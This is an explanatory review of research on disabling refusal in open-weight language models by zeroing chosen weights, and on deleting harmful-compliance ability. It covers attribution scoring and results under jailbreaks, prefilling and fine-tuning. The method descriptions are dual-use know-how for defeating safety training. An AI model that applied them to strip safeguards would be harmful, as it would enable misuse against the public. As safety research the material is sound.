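# Removing Refusal and Other Learned Behaviours by Deleting Model Weights, and Why the Removal May Not Last

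## What refusal is, what deleting weights means, and who can undo it

Refusal is a large language model's learned tendency to decline requests for harmful content. Developers teach it during training, and it is one of the main safeguards against misuse of a chat model. Researchers have found that they can remove a learned behaviour without further training by changing a small, chosen group of the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to zero. They have removed refusal this way, so that the model answers requests it used to decline. They have also removed much of a model's ability to carry out harmful requests. The removal may not last, because anyone who has the weights can train the model again.

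### Weights, layers and training

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are usually billions of numbers set during training.

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a design in which text passes through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about eight billion weights, has 36 layers. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer revises. The layer's attention block first lets each token draw on the tokens before it, so that a variable name in a computer program can pick up information from the line that defined it. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP block, then transforms each token's numbers separately. Both blocks consist largely of weight matrices, which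 are tables of numbers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes any single weight as Wᵢⱼ, the number in row i and column j of one of these matrices.

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. For example, a model learns the programming language Perl during pretraining because its training text contains Perl programs and discussions of them. It can learn hazardous material in the same way.

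The later stages use far less data and mostly shape how the model uses what it has absorbed. OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints from successive stages, went through a typical sequence. Supervised fine-tuning gave it example answers to imitate. Preference training then showed it pairs of answers and shifted it towards the better one, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for answers that scored well. Refusal training is the part of these stages that teaches a model to decline. Its examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, or mark the refusal as the better of two answers. It does not reward the model for losing what it absorbed in pretraining.

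Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a small set of examples. A developer can use it to teach the model to refuse requests, and someone else with access to the weights can use it to teach the model to comply with them.

### What setting a weight to zero does

A weight matrix turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers y by taking weighted sums:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

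Setting one weight Wᵢⱼ to zero removes one term from one of these sums. Input j then stops contributing to output i through that connection, whatever text the model is reading, and all other connections stay the same. Engineers have pruned neural networks this way since the 1980s to make them smaller and cheaper to run, so they look for the weights that matter least. In the experiments on refusal and harmful compliance, researchers instead look for weights that matter a great deal to one behaviour and little to everything else. To estimate which weights those are, they need example texts of that behaviour and of other behaviour.

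"Deletion" is a slightly misleading word for setting a weight to zero. The matrix keeps its size, and the zero is stored in the model's file like any other value. Later training can move it away from zero or adjust neighbouring weights to compensate for the lost weight.

Unlearning differs from pruning but has an overlapping purpose. The term comes from machine-learning research on privacy, which dealt with people asking a company to delete their data after a model had trained on it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, trace how the term widened to cover attempts to stop a generative model from producing certain content. In safety research it usually means further training or editing that aims to make a model lose particular knowledge or a skill. Such training typically makes small changes to many weights, whereas pruning deletes a few.

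### Deleting refusal and deleting compliance

"Removing behaviour by deleting weights" covers two questions with opposite aims. Perl is a harmless example for both. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) used Perl as a stand-in for dangerous skills so they could study removal without training any model on hazardous material.

A developer might train a model to decline every request for a Perl program. Someone could then try to delete either the refusal or the compliance, which is the model's ability to write the program once it stops refusing. Deleting the refusal would make the model write Perl on request again and show the developer that the safeguard depended on a few weights. Deleting the compliance would mean that safety no longer rests on refusal alone, because a user who got past the refusal with a jailbreak (a prompt or other technique that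 circumvents it) would still not get a working program.

A single experiment can use both kinds of deletion. Orgad and colleagues pruned weights behind harmful compliance, then disabled refusal in the same models to check that harmful output had not dropped merely because the models refused more often.

### Behaviour, ability and knowledge

Deleting weights may remove only a model's behaviour, or also its ability, or also its knowledge. In the case of Perl, the behaviour is what the model does when someone asks for a Perl program in the ordinary way. The ability is whether any prompt can get it to write a working program. The knowledge is the information about Perl that its weights still hold, which may show up in other tasks, such as recognising code as Perl. A model that can no longer write Perl but still recognises it has lost the ability and kept at least some of the knowledge.

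| What the removal reached | Asked for a Perl program | Asked again with refusal bypassed | Shown some code and asked which language it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Declines | Writes a working program | Recognises Perl |
| Ability | Declines or fails | Produces broken code | Recognises Perl |
| Knowledge | Declines or fails | Produces broken code | Cannot tell |

Researchers have measured these differences mostly on facts. Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, such as what the capital of Canada is, and both copies refused all 159 test questions kept out of the training. They then had a much smaller model suggest candidate answers, and asked the refusing models a yes-or-no question about each candidate. When the true answer was among the candidates, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, against 96.2% for the untouched model, so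 they still had most of the knowledge they refused to give. The experiment is weaker evidence that someone could gain new information this way, because the refusing models were right on 83.7% of all 159 questions, while the small model's own majority answer was right on 85.2%.

In a second experiment in the same work, Proud and Fram tested separately whether models could produce an answer and whether they could recognise it. They used an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representations of the target facts. After the deepest of these edits, the models ranked the true completion of a sentence first in only 47% to 60% of cases, yet they still identified the true answer for every fact tested when given yes-or-no questions. All of these edits also damaged the models' other abilities more than the experimenters' limit allowed, so some of the lost performance may reflect general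 harm.

For Perl, Proud and Fram ran the programs that the edited models wrote and counted how many passed their tests. A low score means that a model had lost the ability to write working Perl, but it does not measure whether the model could still recognise the language or how much it still knew about it.

Knowledge is the hardest of the three to remove and to define. Bogen and colleagues note that information can't be deleted from a model like an entry from a database, because nobody can point to the weights that hold one fact and nothing else. The usual standard for complete removal is a new model trained from scratch on data without the unwanted material. Training one is often too expensive, and the new model may still be able to produce such material, since models generalise beyond their training data. For example, a model that had never seen a Perl program might still write passable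 fragments of one, having learned related languages and read descriptions of Perl.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a test that takes less work. The experimenter fine-tunes the edited model on some of the removed facts and then asks it about the others. If accuracy on the others rises, the information was still in the weights and the fine-tuning only made it accessible again. This reasoning holds for independent facts, such as the birthdays of unrelated people, but is harder to apply to Perl, where relearning part of the syntax helps with the rest.

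### Who holds the weights

With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and people use the model through an app or a programming interface. Only the developer can prune the model. It normally controls further training too, though some developers sell a fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues cite work in which researchers used these services to elicit harmful behaviour from models. The developer can also filter requests, ban users and replace a faulty version. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version.

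Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and change its weights. They can also easily switch off any filters the developer supplies with it. The developer can take down the original file or issue a corrected one, but has no reliable way to stop people who already have the old version from using and sharing it. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not withdraw. Openness also has large benefits, including private hosting and independent safety research. Deletion experiments require access to the weights.

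Having a model's weights does not mean having everything used to make them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it immediately, but would usually have to assemble their own data to retrain it from scratch.

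A developer who removes the Perl skill from a closed model therefore has to worry mainly about users recovering it with clever prompts. If the developer releases the model's weights, strangers can also try to restore the skill by fine-tuning.

Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by roughly three to six months on general capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each leading open model's score on a common index and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer. The research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months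 for the first part of 2026.

The gap has been somewhat wider for hacking skills, an area of particular concern for misuse. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

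### Durability as a cost

No change to a model's weights can make a skill impossible to recover. As Proud and Fram point out, an attacker with enough computing power can train a model from scratch. A developer can only hope to make recovery difficult, or "sufficiently onerous", in the words of Casper and colleagues. The durability of a removal is therefore measured by how much fine-tuning or editing it takes to bring the behaviour back.

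Proud and Fram turn this into a test with two conditions. Write θ₀ for the original weights and θ for the weights after the removal. Leaving aside a detail about numerical precision, the conditions are:

- U(θ₀) − U(θ) ≤ ε, where U measures the abilities that the developer wants to keep
- M(a(θ), f) ≤ τ for every attack a that costs no more than a budget B, and for every question format f in the test

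Here M is performance on the removed skill after the attack. In the Perl example, ε limits how much worse the model may become at Python and other tasks, and τ is the largest share of Perl problems that it may still solve after someone has tried to restore the skill. Without the first condition, a developer could meet the second by ruining the whole model. A claim of durability under the second condition applies only to a given attack budget, since a removal that withstands a hundred training examples may fail at a thousand. A failed attack shows only that this attack did not work with that budget.

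The training needed to restore a deleted behaviour could range from a full training run to fine-tuning on a few examples. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b from scratch took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Proud and Fram made five edits that removed much of Qwen3-8B's Perl ability while staying within their limits on side effects, and in every case fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance.

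An attacker also has alternatives to retraining. If the ability to write Perl has been deleted from one published model but not from another of similar strength, the easiest way to get a Perl program is to download the intact model, however durable the deletion is.

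## What happens when the weights behind refusal are deleted

In 2024, researchers disabled refusal in two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models by deleting weights. In 2026, researchers did the same in newer Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The models then answered most harmful requests and kept most of their performance on ordinary tasks. All of them are small compared with the largest open models of late 2026, so the result may not apply to those.

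### The first experiment

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated why safety training is so easy to undo. They suspected that refusal depends on a small number of weights that do little else. They used the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights, partly because Meta had trained them extensively to refuse.

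Such weights are hard to isolate because refusing a request also takes general ability. To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise that fraud is illegal and write a sensible reply. When Wei and colleagues simply deleted the weights most important to refusal, the smaller model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and language understanding fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. That is no better than random guessing, which would score about 0.375 because three of the tests offer two possible answers and three offer four. Many of the weights used for refusal are evidently also needed for the model's other abilities.

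Wei and colleagues then spared the weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions. Deleting less than 3% of the model's weights now raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. When they combined the deletion with a jailbreak, deleting less than 1% was enough, and accuracy stayed above 0.53.

The side effects were larger than these figures suggest, because a model whose accuracy falls from 0.58 to 0.5 has lost about 40% of its lead over random guessing. Wei and colleagues also measured compliance generously, counting any answer without a typical refusal phrase, even if it was rambling or useless.

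### Freezing the weights behind refusal

If refusal depended only on a few weights, a developer could protect it by preventing later training from changing them. Wei and colleagues tested this on the smaller Llama 2 model. They froze the weights most important to refusal, keeping their values fixed, and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions and answers. Even harmless fine-tuning of this kind tends to weaken refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model then failed to refuse.

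| Weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped against ten examples. Against fifty, holding almost half of the model fixed made no difference at all.

Refusal depends on the weights behind it, but a model can stop refusing even if those weights are frozen during fine-tuning. Their inputs come from earlier layers, which fine-tuning can still change, and later layers can learn to respond differently to their outputs. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the existing mechanism, though they did not trace one.

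### Two ways to delete refusal

Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in a Llama 3.1 model and two Qwen2.5 models. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it gave specific and relevant information, which is a stricter test than checking for the absence of refusal phrases. With refusal deleted and no other jailbreak, the three models' average scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.69, so their answers had real content.

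Orgad and colleagues removed refusal in two ways. The first, a method from Wei and colleagues, deletes weights that help the model write refusals. The second deletes weights that suppress harmful answers, and it removed about 1/2,600 as many weights as the first. Orgad and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether requests were harmful, without answering them.

| Model | Weights deleted | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests judged harmful | Harmless requests judged harmful | Trivia questions right |
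|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 85% | 99% | 2% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Larger set | 11% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Smaller set | 6% | 99% | 39% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 99% | 0% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Larger set | 19% | 18% | 12% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Smaller set | 4% | 63% | 0% | 69% |

Trivia scores fell by five points at most, but the models became worse at judging harm. A developer who checked only standard benchmarks would overlook this damage. Llama began to call harmless requests harmful, and Qwen began to miss harmful ones. Deleting the larger set of weights also made Qwen's explanations confused. When asked why a request about pirating software was harmful, it answered that "pirate software" might mean software for pirate-themed games.

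In the Llama model, the overlap between the two sets of weights was 0.02%. The meaning of this figure depends on how Orgad and colleagues calculated it. A common measure divides the number of shared weights by the number that appear in either set. Because one set is so much larger, this measure could not exceed about 0.04% here, so a value of 0.02% would mean that about half of the smaller set is also in the larger one. If the figure is a percentage of the smaller set, the two sets share almost no weights. The result would show that refusal has two separate weak points only in this second case.

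### How many layers the deletion has to reach

Orgad and colleagues then tested whether refusal works like a gate, a narrow point through which the decision has to pass. They deleted only the weights from the larger set that lay within a run of consecutive layers, and looked for a short run where this worked about as well as deleting the whole set. They decided beforehand that a run longer than a quarter of the model would not count as a gate.

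Deleting weights in five consecutive layers out of 32 was enough to remove refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. It took six of 48 layers in Qwen2.5-14B and seven of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. These runs make up 11% to 16% of each model's layers and are at or somewhat above the middle. The deletion left most of the weights in those layers untouched, so it changed a much smaller percentage of the model's weights. The same kind of search found no comparably short run of layers for harmful compliance.

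The finding supports the idea of a gate, but the search was for a run that worked and did not rule out others. A model could have several places where a small deletion stops refusal.

Deletion identifies weights that refusal cannot work without, but it does not show that refusal is "stored" in them. A lamp goes out if someone cuts its cable near the plug or near the bulb, and neither cut shows where the light comes from. Orgad and colleagues make a similar point about the weights behind harmful compliance, noting that the model collapses when all other weights are deleted.

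Wei and colleagues examined attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Activity in more than half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, but deleting the most accurate heads disabled refusal less cleanly than deleting selected individual weights. Information about harm is therefore available in many parts of the model, including parts that contribute little to refusal.

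*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual model detects harm in earlier layers and produces the refusal in later ones. The effect of strengthening the early harm signal during a single pass through the network did not reach the later layers. Strengthening the signal again for every new token restored much of the refusal. In that model, refusal happens over the course of writing an answer, so no single layer contains the whole process.

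### Copying refusal into another model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights instead of deleting them. They moved selected weights from a model with safety training into a model of the same design without safety training, and repeated this for other pairs. If the second model began to refuse, the copied weights carried at least part of the behaviour.

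The main pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and the DeepSeek model it is based on. Zong and colleagues collected 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Copying all the safety-trained model's MLP weights into the other model produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8. The MLP blocks in these models hold several times as many weights as the attention blocks, which may explain part of the gap. But the result also fits an earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that the weights for safety and those for ordinary tasks overlap less in MLP blocks than in attention blocks.

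The copied MLP weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests that Zong and colleagues selected to test for excessive refusal. Copying the attention weights caused only two such refusals. In this pair of models, justified and unjustified refusals seem to depend largely on the same weights.

Zong and colleagues next copied the MLP weights in groups of four layers. Copying layers 8 to 11, about a third of the way through the network, had the largest effect of any single group but produced only 13 refusals in 100. The second pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B, shows even more clearly that the groups work together. On one set of 30 requests, copying each of the eight groups separately produced three refusals in total, while copying all eight at once produced 21.

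Copying more weights did not always increase refusals. In the RealSafe pair, copying six groups produced 64 refusals in 100 and copying all seven produced 61, a difference that could easily be chance. But on a smaller set, refusals fell from 24 to 19 out of 30 when the last group was added, and they declined at some point in five of the six sequences that Zong and colleagues tried.

These results are compatible with what Orgad and colleagues found in their search, although the models differ. Damaging a few layers can break refusal even though copying a few layers is not enough to create it. The copying experiments cover only two pairs of models, each model with 7 to 8 billion weights. Zong and colleagues also chose requests on which the two models in each pair disagreed.

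### The dispute over whether refusal is localised

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a part of the model specific to safety and found none. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Comparing a model's weights before and after safety training gives the main directions of change, each combining many weights. Some proposed defences rely on the assumption that these directions are specific to safety, so a developer could filter later training to keep only the useful part.

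Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. They then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness and maths performance fell at similar rates. In a separate comparison, the changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from maths training than with a reversal of the original alignment training.

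This finding contradicts the deletion experiments less than it seems to. Ponkshe and colleagues examined directions that run through whole weight matrices, while Wei, Orgad and their colleagues deleted selected individual weights. They also investigated different questions, and both results can hold. A model may need a few particular weights to refuse, even though the training that teaches or removes refusal changes the model in much the same way as any other training. The freezing experiment supports this, since ordinary fine-tuning got around refusal without changing the weights most important to it.

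Researchers who study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, have had a similar disagreement. As Zong and colleagues summarise it, Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in the activations strongly controlled refusal in each model they studied, while Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that several directions can do so.

Later work suggests that the effect of deleting these weights varies between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested three estimates of a refusal direction in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Removing the first reversed 4% of refusals, and removing the second reversed none. Removing the third stopped 88% of refusals, but only because it made the model's text incoherent. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the attention heads most closely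 tied to refusal are in late layers in fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models but are spread over early and middle layers in a Gemma model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied mostly small models and found no single attention head or layer that was necessary for refusal.

In the Llama and Qwen models tested, deleting a small, well-chosen set of weights is enough to disable refusal. The evidence does not show that these weights contain refusal, or that models from other families have a similar weak point. The gpt-oss-20b result is a reason for caution about newer models in particular, although it concerns activations and the experiment did not test deleting weights.

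### Whether deleted refusal comes back

A developer could try to restore refusal by repeating the safety training. A search found no experiment that selectively deleted the weights behind refusal and then measured how much training was needed to restore it.

The closest available test comes from research on making models smaller. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They chose the layers that changed the model's internal representations least, without regard to refusal. They tested whether the models still refused unsafe requests and answered harmless ones that sounded similar. The models kept 29% to 64% of their original margin above chance.

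In the Qwen model, retraining on data that included refusals of harmful requests restored refusal. Refusal can therefore return after considerable damage, but we can infer little from this about selective deletion. Removing whole layers also destroyed nearly all of the models' ability to solve maths problems and call software tools, and the retraining data covered several other skills.

The amount of training used to teach refusal gives a rough idea of how much might be needed to restore it. According to Zong and colleagues, the safety training of RealSafe-R1-7B used about 15,000 examples. A model that has lost only a small set of weights might need fewer, since it keeps much of what it learned. It could need more if the deletion has also impaired its ability to recognise harm, as happened with Qwen2.5-14B.

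## What happens when the weights behind harmful compliance are deleted

In April 2026, Orgad and colleagues tried to remove the ability to answer harmful requests from the same three models in which they had disabled refusal. They deleted between 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model's weights, or at most 80,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful answers almost disappeared under most jailbreaks, and scores on ordinary tests fell by about five points or less. The strongest test still drew harmful content from all three models. The deletion also made the models more likely to refuse or apologise in response to harmless questions.

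### Deleting a skill neuron by neuron

The method builds on earlier attempts to find the parts of a model that matter more for one kind of text than for another. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) took several models with up to about seven billion weights and removed their ability to predict computer code. They chose coding because it is a powerful skill that researchers can study with little risk.

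They deleted neurons instead of single weights. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers that a block computes, and deleting it means setting to zero all the weights that lead into it and out of it. Each neuron n received a score:

Score(n) = I(forget, n) / (I(retain, n) + ε)

Here I is the neuron's average activity on a set of text, ignoring sign, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The "forget" text was code, and the "retain" text was general writing with most of the code filtered out. A neuron with an average activity of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6, while one with 0.6 on both scores about 1 and so stays in the model longer. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after every step, because other parts of a network sometimes take over a deleted part's function.

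In the largest OPT model tested, a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, deletions that reduced accuracy on code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by 5%. When accuracy on code fell by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general writing, as one would expect of skills that have more in common.

The results also varied with the part of the model and how it was trained. In a smaller OPT model, deleting MLP neurons produced a gap of up to 60 percentage points between the losses on code and general text, while deleting attention neurons produced a gap of only 28. In a similar-sized Pythia model, the two gaps were almost equal, at 46 and 47 points. Unlike OPT, Pythia was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to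 make skills harder to separate and found the opposite, though the model families differ in other ways too.

The same approach worked on toxic language. Deleting 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, cut the toxic share of its generated comments from 3.5% to 0.3% and slightly reduced its ability to predict ordinary text. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that deletion removes a behaviour more thoroughly than methods that cover it up. They did not test this by retraining the models because they considered retraining too expensive.

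### Scoring a single weight

Deleting a neuron removes thousands of weights at once, and some of them may serve other tasks. Orgad and colleagues worked with single weights, so they needed to know how much each one contributes to a harmful answer. They estimated this because it wasn't feasible to measure it directly by setting each of the eight billion weights to zero in turn.

The estimate starts from the loss L, which measures how improbable the model finds a given text. If the loss on a harmful answer is high, the model is unlikely to write that answer. The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight W increases, and a computer can calculate it for every weight in the model together. The score of a weight is

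I = W × ∂L/∂W

Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W. For small changes, the change in the loss is roughly the change in the weight times the gradient:

L(weight at zero) − L(weight unchanged) ≈ −W × ∂L/∂W = −I

A negative score therefore means that deleting the weight should raise the loss on the harmful answer. For example, a weight of 0.8 with a gradient of −0.05 has a score of 0.8 × −0.05 = −0.04, so deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.04. If L is the average loss per token, each token of the harmful answer becomes about 4% less probable on average. This weight is a candidate for deletion, unless it is also important for ordinary tasks.

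A weight of −0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 has a score of +0.01, so deleting it should lower the loss by about 0.01 and make the harmful answer slightly more probable. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign of the score so that they can leave such weights alone. If they ranked weights only by the size of the score, they would delete some that make harmful answers less probable.

The numbers in these examples are much larger than typical scores in a real model, where the effect comes from deleting tens of thousands of weights together. The estimate is also rough, because it assumes that the loss changes linearly as a weight is reduced to zero and it considers each weight separately. If two weights do the same job, deleting either one may change little, so both can receive low scores even though deleting both would matter. The scores help choose which weights to delete, but only tests on the edited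 model can show whether the choice was good.

### Choosing which weights to delete

Orgad and colleagues calculated the scores on 412 harmful requests, with answers that each model had written after the researchers disabled its refusal. They also scored every weight on 412 ordinary instructions and answers. For the ordinary text they ignored the sign and used the absolute score |I|, because a large score in either direction suggests that the weight matters to normal performance. They considered the sign too noisy to rely on, although in theory a positive score on ordinary text means that deleting the weight would improve performance.

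The weights to delete are the difference between two sets:

S(p, q) = H(q) \ B(p)

H(q) is the fraction q of weights with the most negative scores on harmful answers. B(p) is the fraction p with the largest absolute scores on ordinary text. The backslash excludes any weight in B(p) from H(q). Suppose the weight of 0.8 from the first example has a gradient of 0.1 on ordinary text, which gives it an absolute score of 0.08. If that score is high enough to put the weight in B(p), the weight stays in the model however much it contributes to harmful answers.

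For Llama, q was 0.004% and p was 0.07%. The deletion removed at most 0.001% of the weights, so the rule must have spared at least three quarters of the candidates. Evidently, most of the weights most important to harmful answers are also among the most important to ordinary text. Wei and colleagues had encountered the same problem with refusal.

For each model, Orgad and colleagues tried many combinations of p and q and picked the one that scored highest on trivia questions while keeping harmfulness below 0.1 on a further 100 requests. They were not trying to reduce harmfulness as much as possible, so other settings might reduce it further.

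### How far harmful answers fell

Orgad and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, as in their refusal experiments. In the strongest test without further training, they disabled refusal and also used prefilling, in which an attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. The table shows the scores on two collections of requests. They had used the first collection to choose the weights and settings, and the figures are for the best setting that lowered the trivia score by no more than five points. The second collection was new.

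| Model | First collection, before deletion | First collection, after deletion | New collection, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

Llama's score on the new collection fell by about half, from 0.67 before the deletion. For the Qwen models, the nearest comparison is their score on new requests with refusal disabled but without prefilling, which was 0.67 for the smaller model and 0.66 for the larger. Compared with those scores, the smaller model's harmfulness fell by about four fifths and the larger model's by less than a third.

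The new collection is a better guide to what an attacker would get, because attackers choose their own requests. The gap between the collections is widest for the largest model. The deletion seems to have worked best on the kind of request that Orgad and colleagues used to design it, and it worked only partly on other requests.

Other jailbreaks did much worse against the edited models. In one test, Orgad and colleagues translated harmful requests into nine languages, from Chinese to Swahili, and added a well-known jailbreak instruction in English. Average harmfulness across these languages and English was between 0.15 and 0.34 before the deletion and 0.002 or less after it. But refusal was still active in this test, and the deletion had made the models refuse more, so the figures don't show how much of the drop came from lost ability.

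The edited Llama model did poorly in a test of many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. With 16 examples, the edited model scored 0.25 for harmfulness and the original scored 0.22. With 256 examples, the edited model scored 0.24 and the original 0.43, so the deletion helped, but much harmful content remained. The two edited Qwen models stayed below 0.05 at every number of examples.

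When the edited models failed to give a harmful answer, they often wrote incoherent text instead. Some got stuck in a loop of half-formed warnings, and others repeated a single letter. On harmful requests, the coherence of Qwen2.5-14B's answers fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the coherence of its trivia answers stayed almost the same. The model had lost some of its ability to write fluently about harmful subjects, rather than learning to give safe answers.

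### The cost to ordinary tasks

Trivia scores fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B. Llama's average score on six reasoning and language tests fell from 0.63 to 0.58, and Qwen's fell from 0.66 to 0.62. These drops in the average removed about a fifth of Llama's margin over random guessing and about a seventh of Qwen's.

These losses are moderate, but a developer whose model competes on benchmarks would notice them. Deleting the smaller set of refusal weights in the same models did less damage, changing the six-test average by one point.

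### Whether the choice of weights mattered

Orgad and colleagues tested whether deleting any 80,000 weights would make a model worse at harmful answers. They deleted random weights that matched their chosen weights in size and in number per matrix, and repeated this three times. Neither harmfulness nor ordinary performance changed in any of the three models, so the effect depends on which weights are deleted. This control is fairly easy to pass, though, because most individual weights in a model of this size have little effect.

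A more demanding control used the same ranking but skipped the top group of weights and deleted the next one. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less. The difference was greatest in the Qwen models under the strongest test. In Llama, deleting the second group was nearly as effective as deleting the first, and it damaged instruction-following more. The ranking therefore puts the weights that matter most to harmful answers first, but there is no sharp cutoff.

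Orgad and colleagues also tested whether their method could remove any skill they targeted. They used 1,000 trivia questions to find the weights behind factual recall, then deleted them. In all three models, the ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. They could remove much of the harmful compliance while keeping most of the factual knowledge, but not the reverse.

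They conclude that factual recall depends on general language machinery that many other abilities also use. The scoring may also contribute, because a harmful answer scores highly only if it contains specific information. A model that has lost facts should therefore score lower even if nothing else about it has changed.

Trivia is only one comparison, and Orgad and colleagues accept that other skills may also be separable. Pochinkov and Schoots's experiments on code suggest that some are, at least in part. They used pretrained models without refusal training, so a skill can become partly separable from a model's other skills without safety training.

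### From one kind of harm to another

A developer cannot collect examples of every harmful request, so deletion is more useful if the weights behind one kind of harmful answer also contribute to other kinds. Orgad and colleagues tested this with categories such as malware, hate speech and violations of privacy. For each pair of categories, they took requests from one, removed any that also belonged to the other, and used the rest to choose which weights to delete. They then tested the edited model on the other category.

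Deleting the weights found using one kind of harmful request also reduced harmful answers of other kinds. The sets of weights for two harmful categories overlapped more with each other than with the weights for trivia. When fewer than 50 requests were used to find the weights, deleting them often damaged the model in general, so Orgad and colleagues left out the pairs for which they had too few requests.

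The shared weights might support something specific to harmful content, or they might support compliance with any request that resembles those a model has learned to refuse. The tests across categories do not distinguish these explanations, because every category used contains requests of a kind that safety training covers.

Harm looks less unified in research on activations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, found that the directions in a model's activations that correspond to harmfulness varied more between types of risk than the directions for refusal did. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that the directions for different kinds of harm are distinct but related in a structured way. These findings concern how a model represents harm when it reads a request, so the model could still use a shared set of weights to write harmful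 answers. But they are a reason not to assume that a single mechanism handles everything to do with harm.

### Recognising harm without producing it

Orgad and colleagues next tested whether the edited models still understood harm. They asked the models to identify harmful requests and to explain why such requests were harmful. The models refused to answer, so at first they seemed to have lost both abilities. When Orgad and colleagues bypassed the refusals by supplying the start of an answer, they found that the models had kept most of their understanding.

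| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-14B, before | Qwen2.5-14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to judge whether a request was harmful | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |
| Refused to explain why a request was harmful | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Harmful requests judged harmful, refusal bypassed | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests judged harmful, refusal bypassed | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
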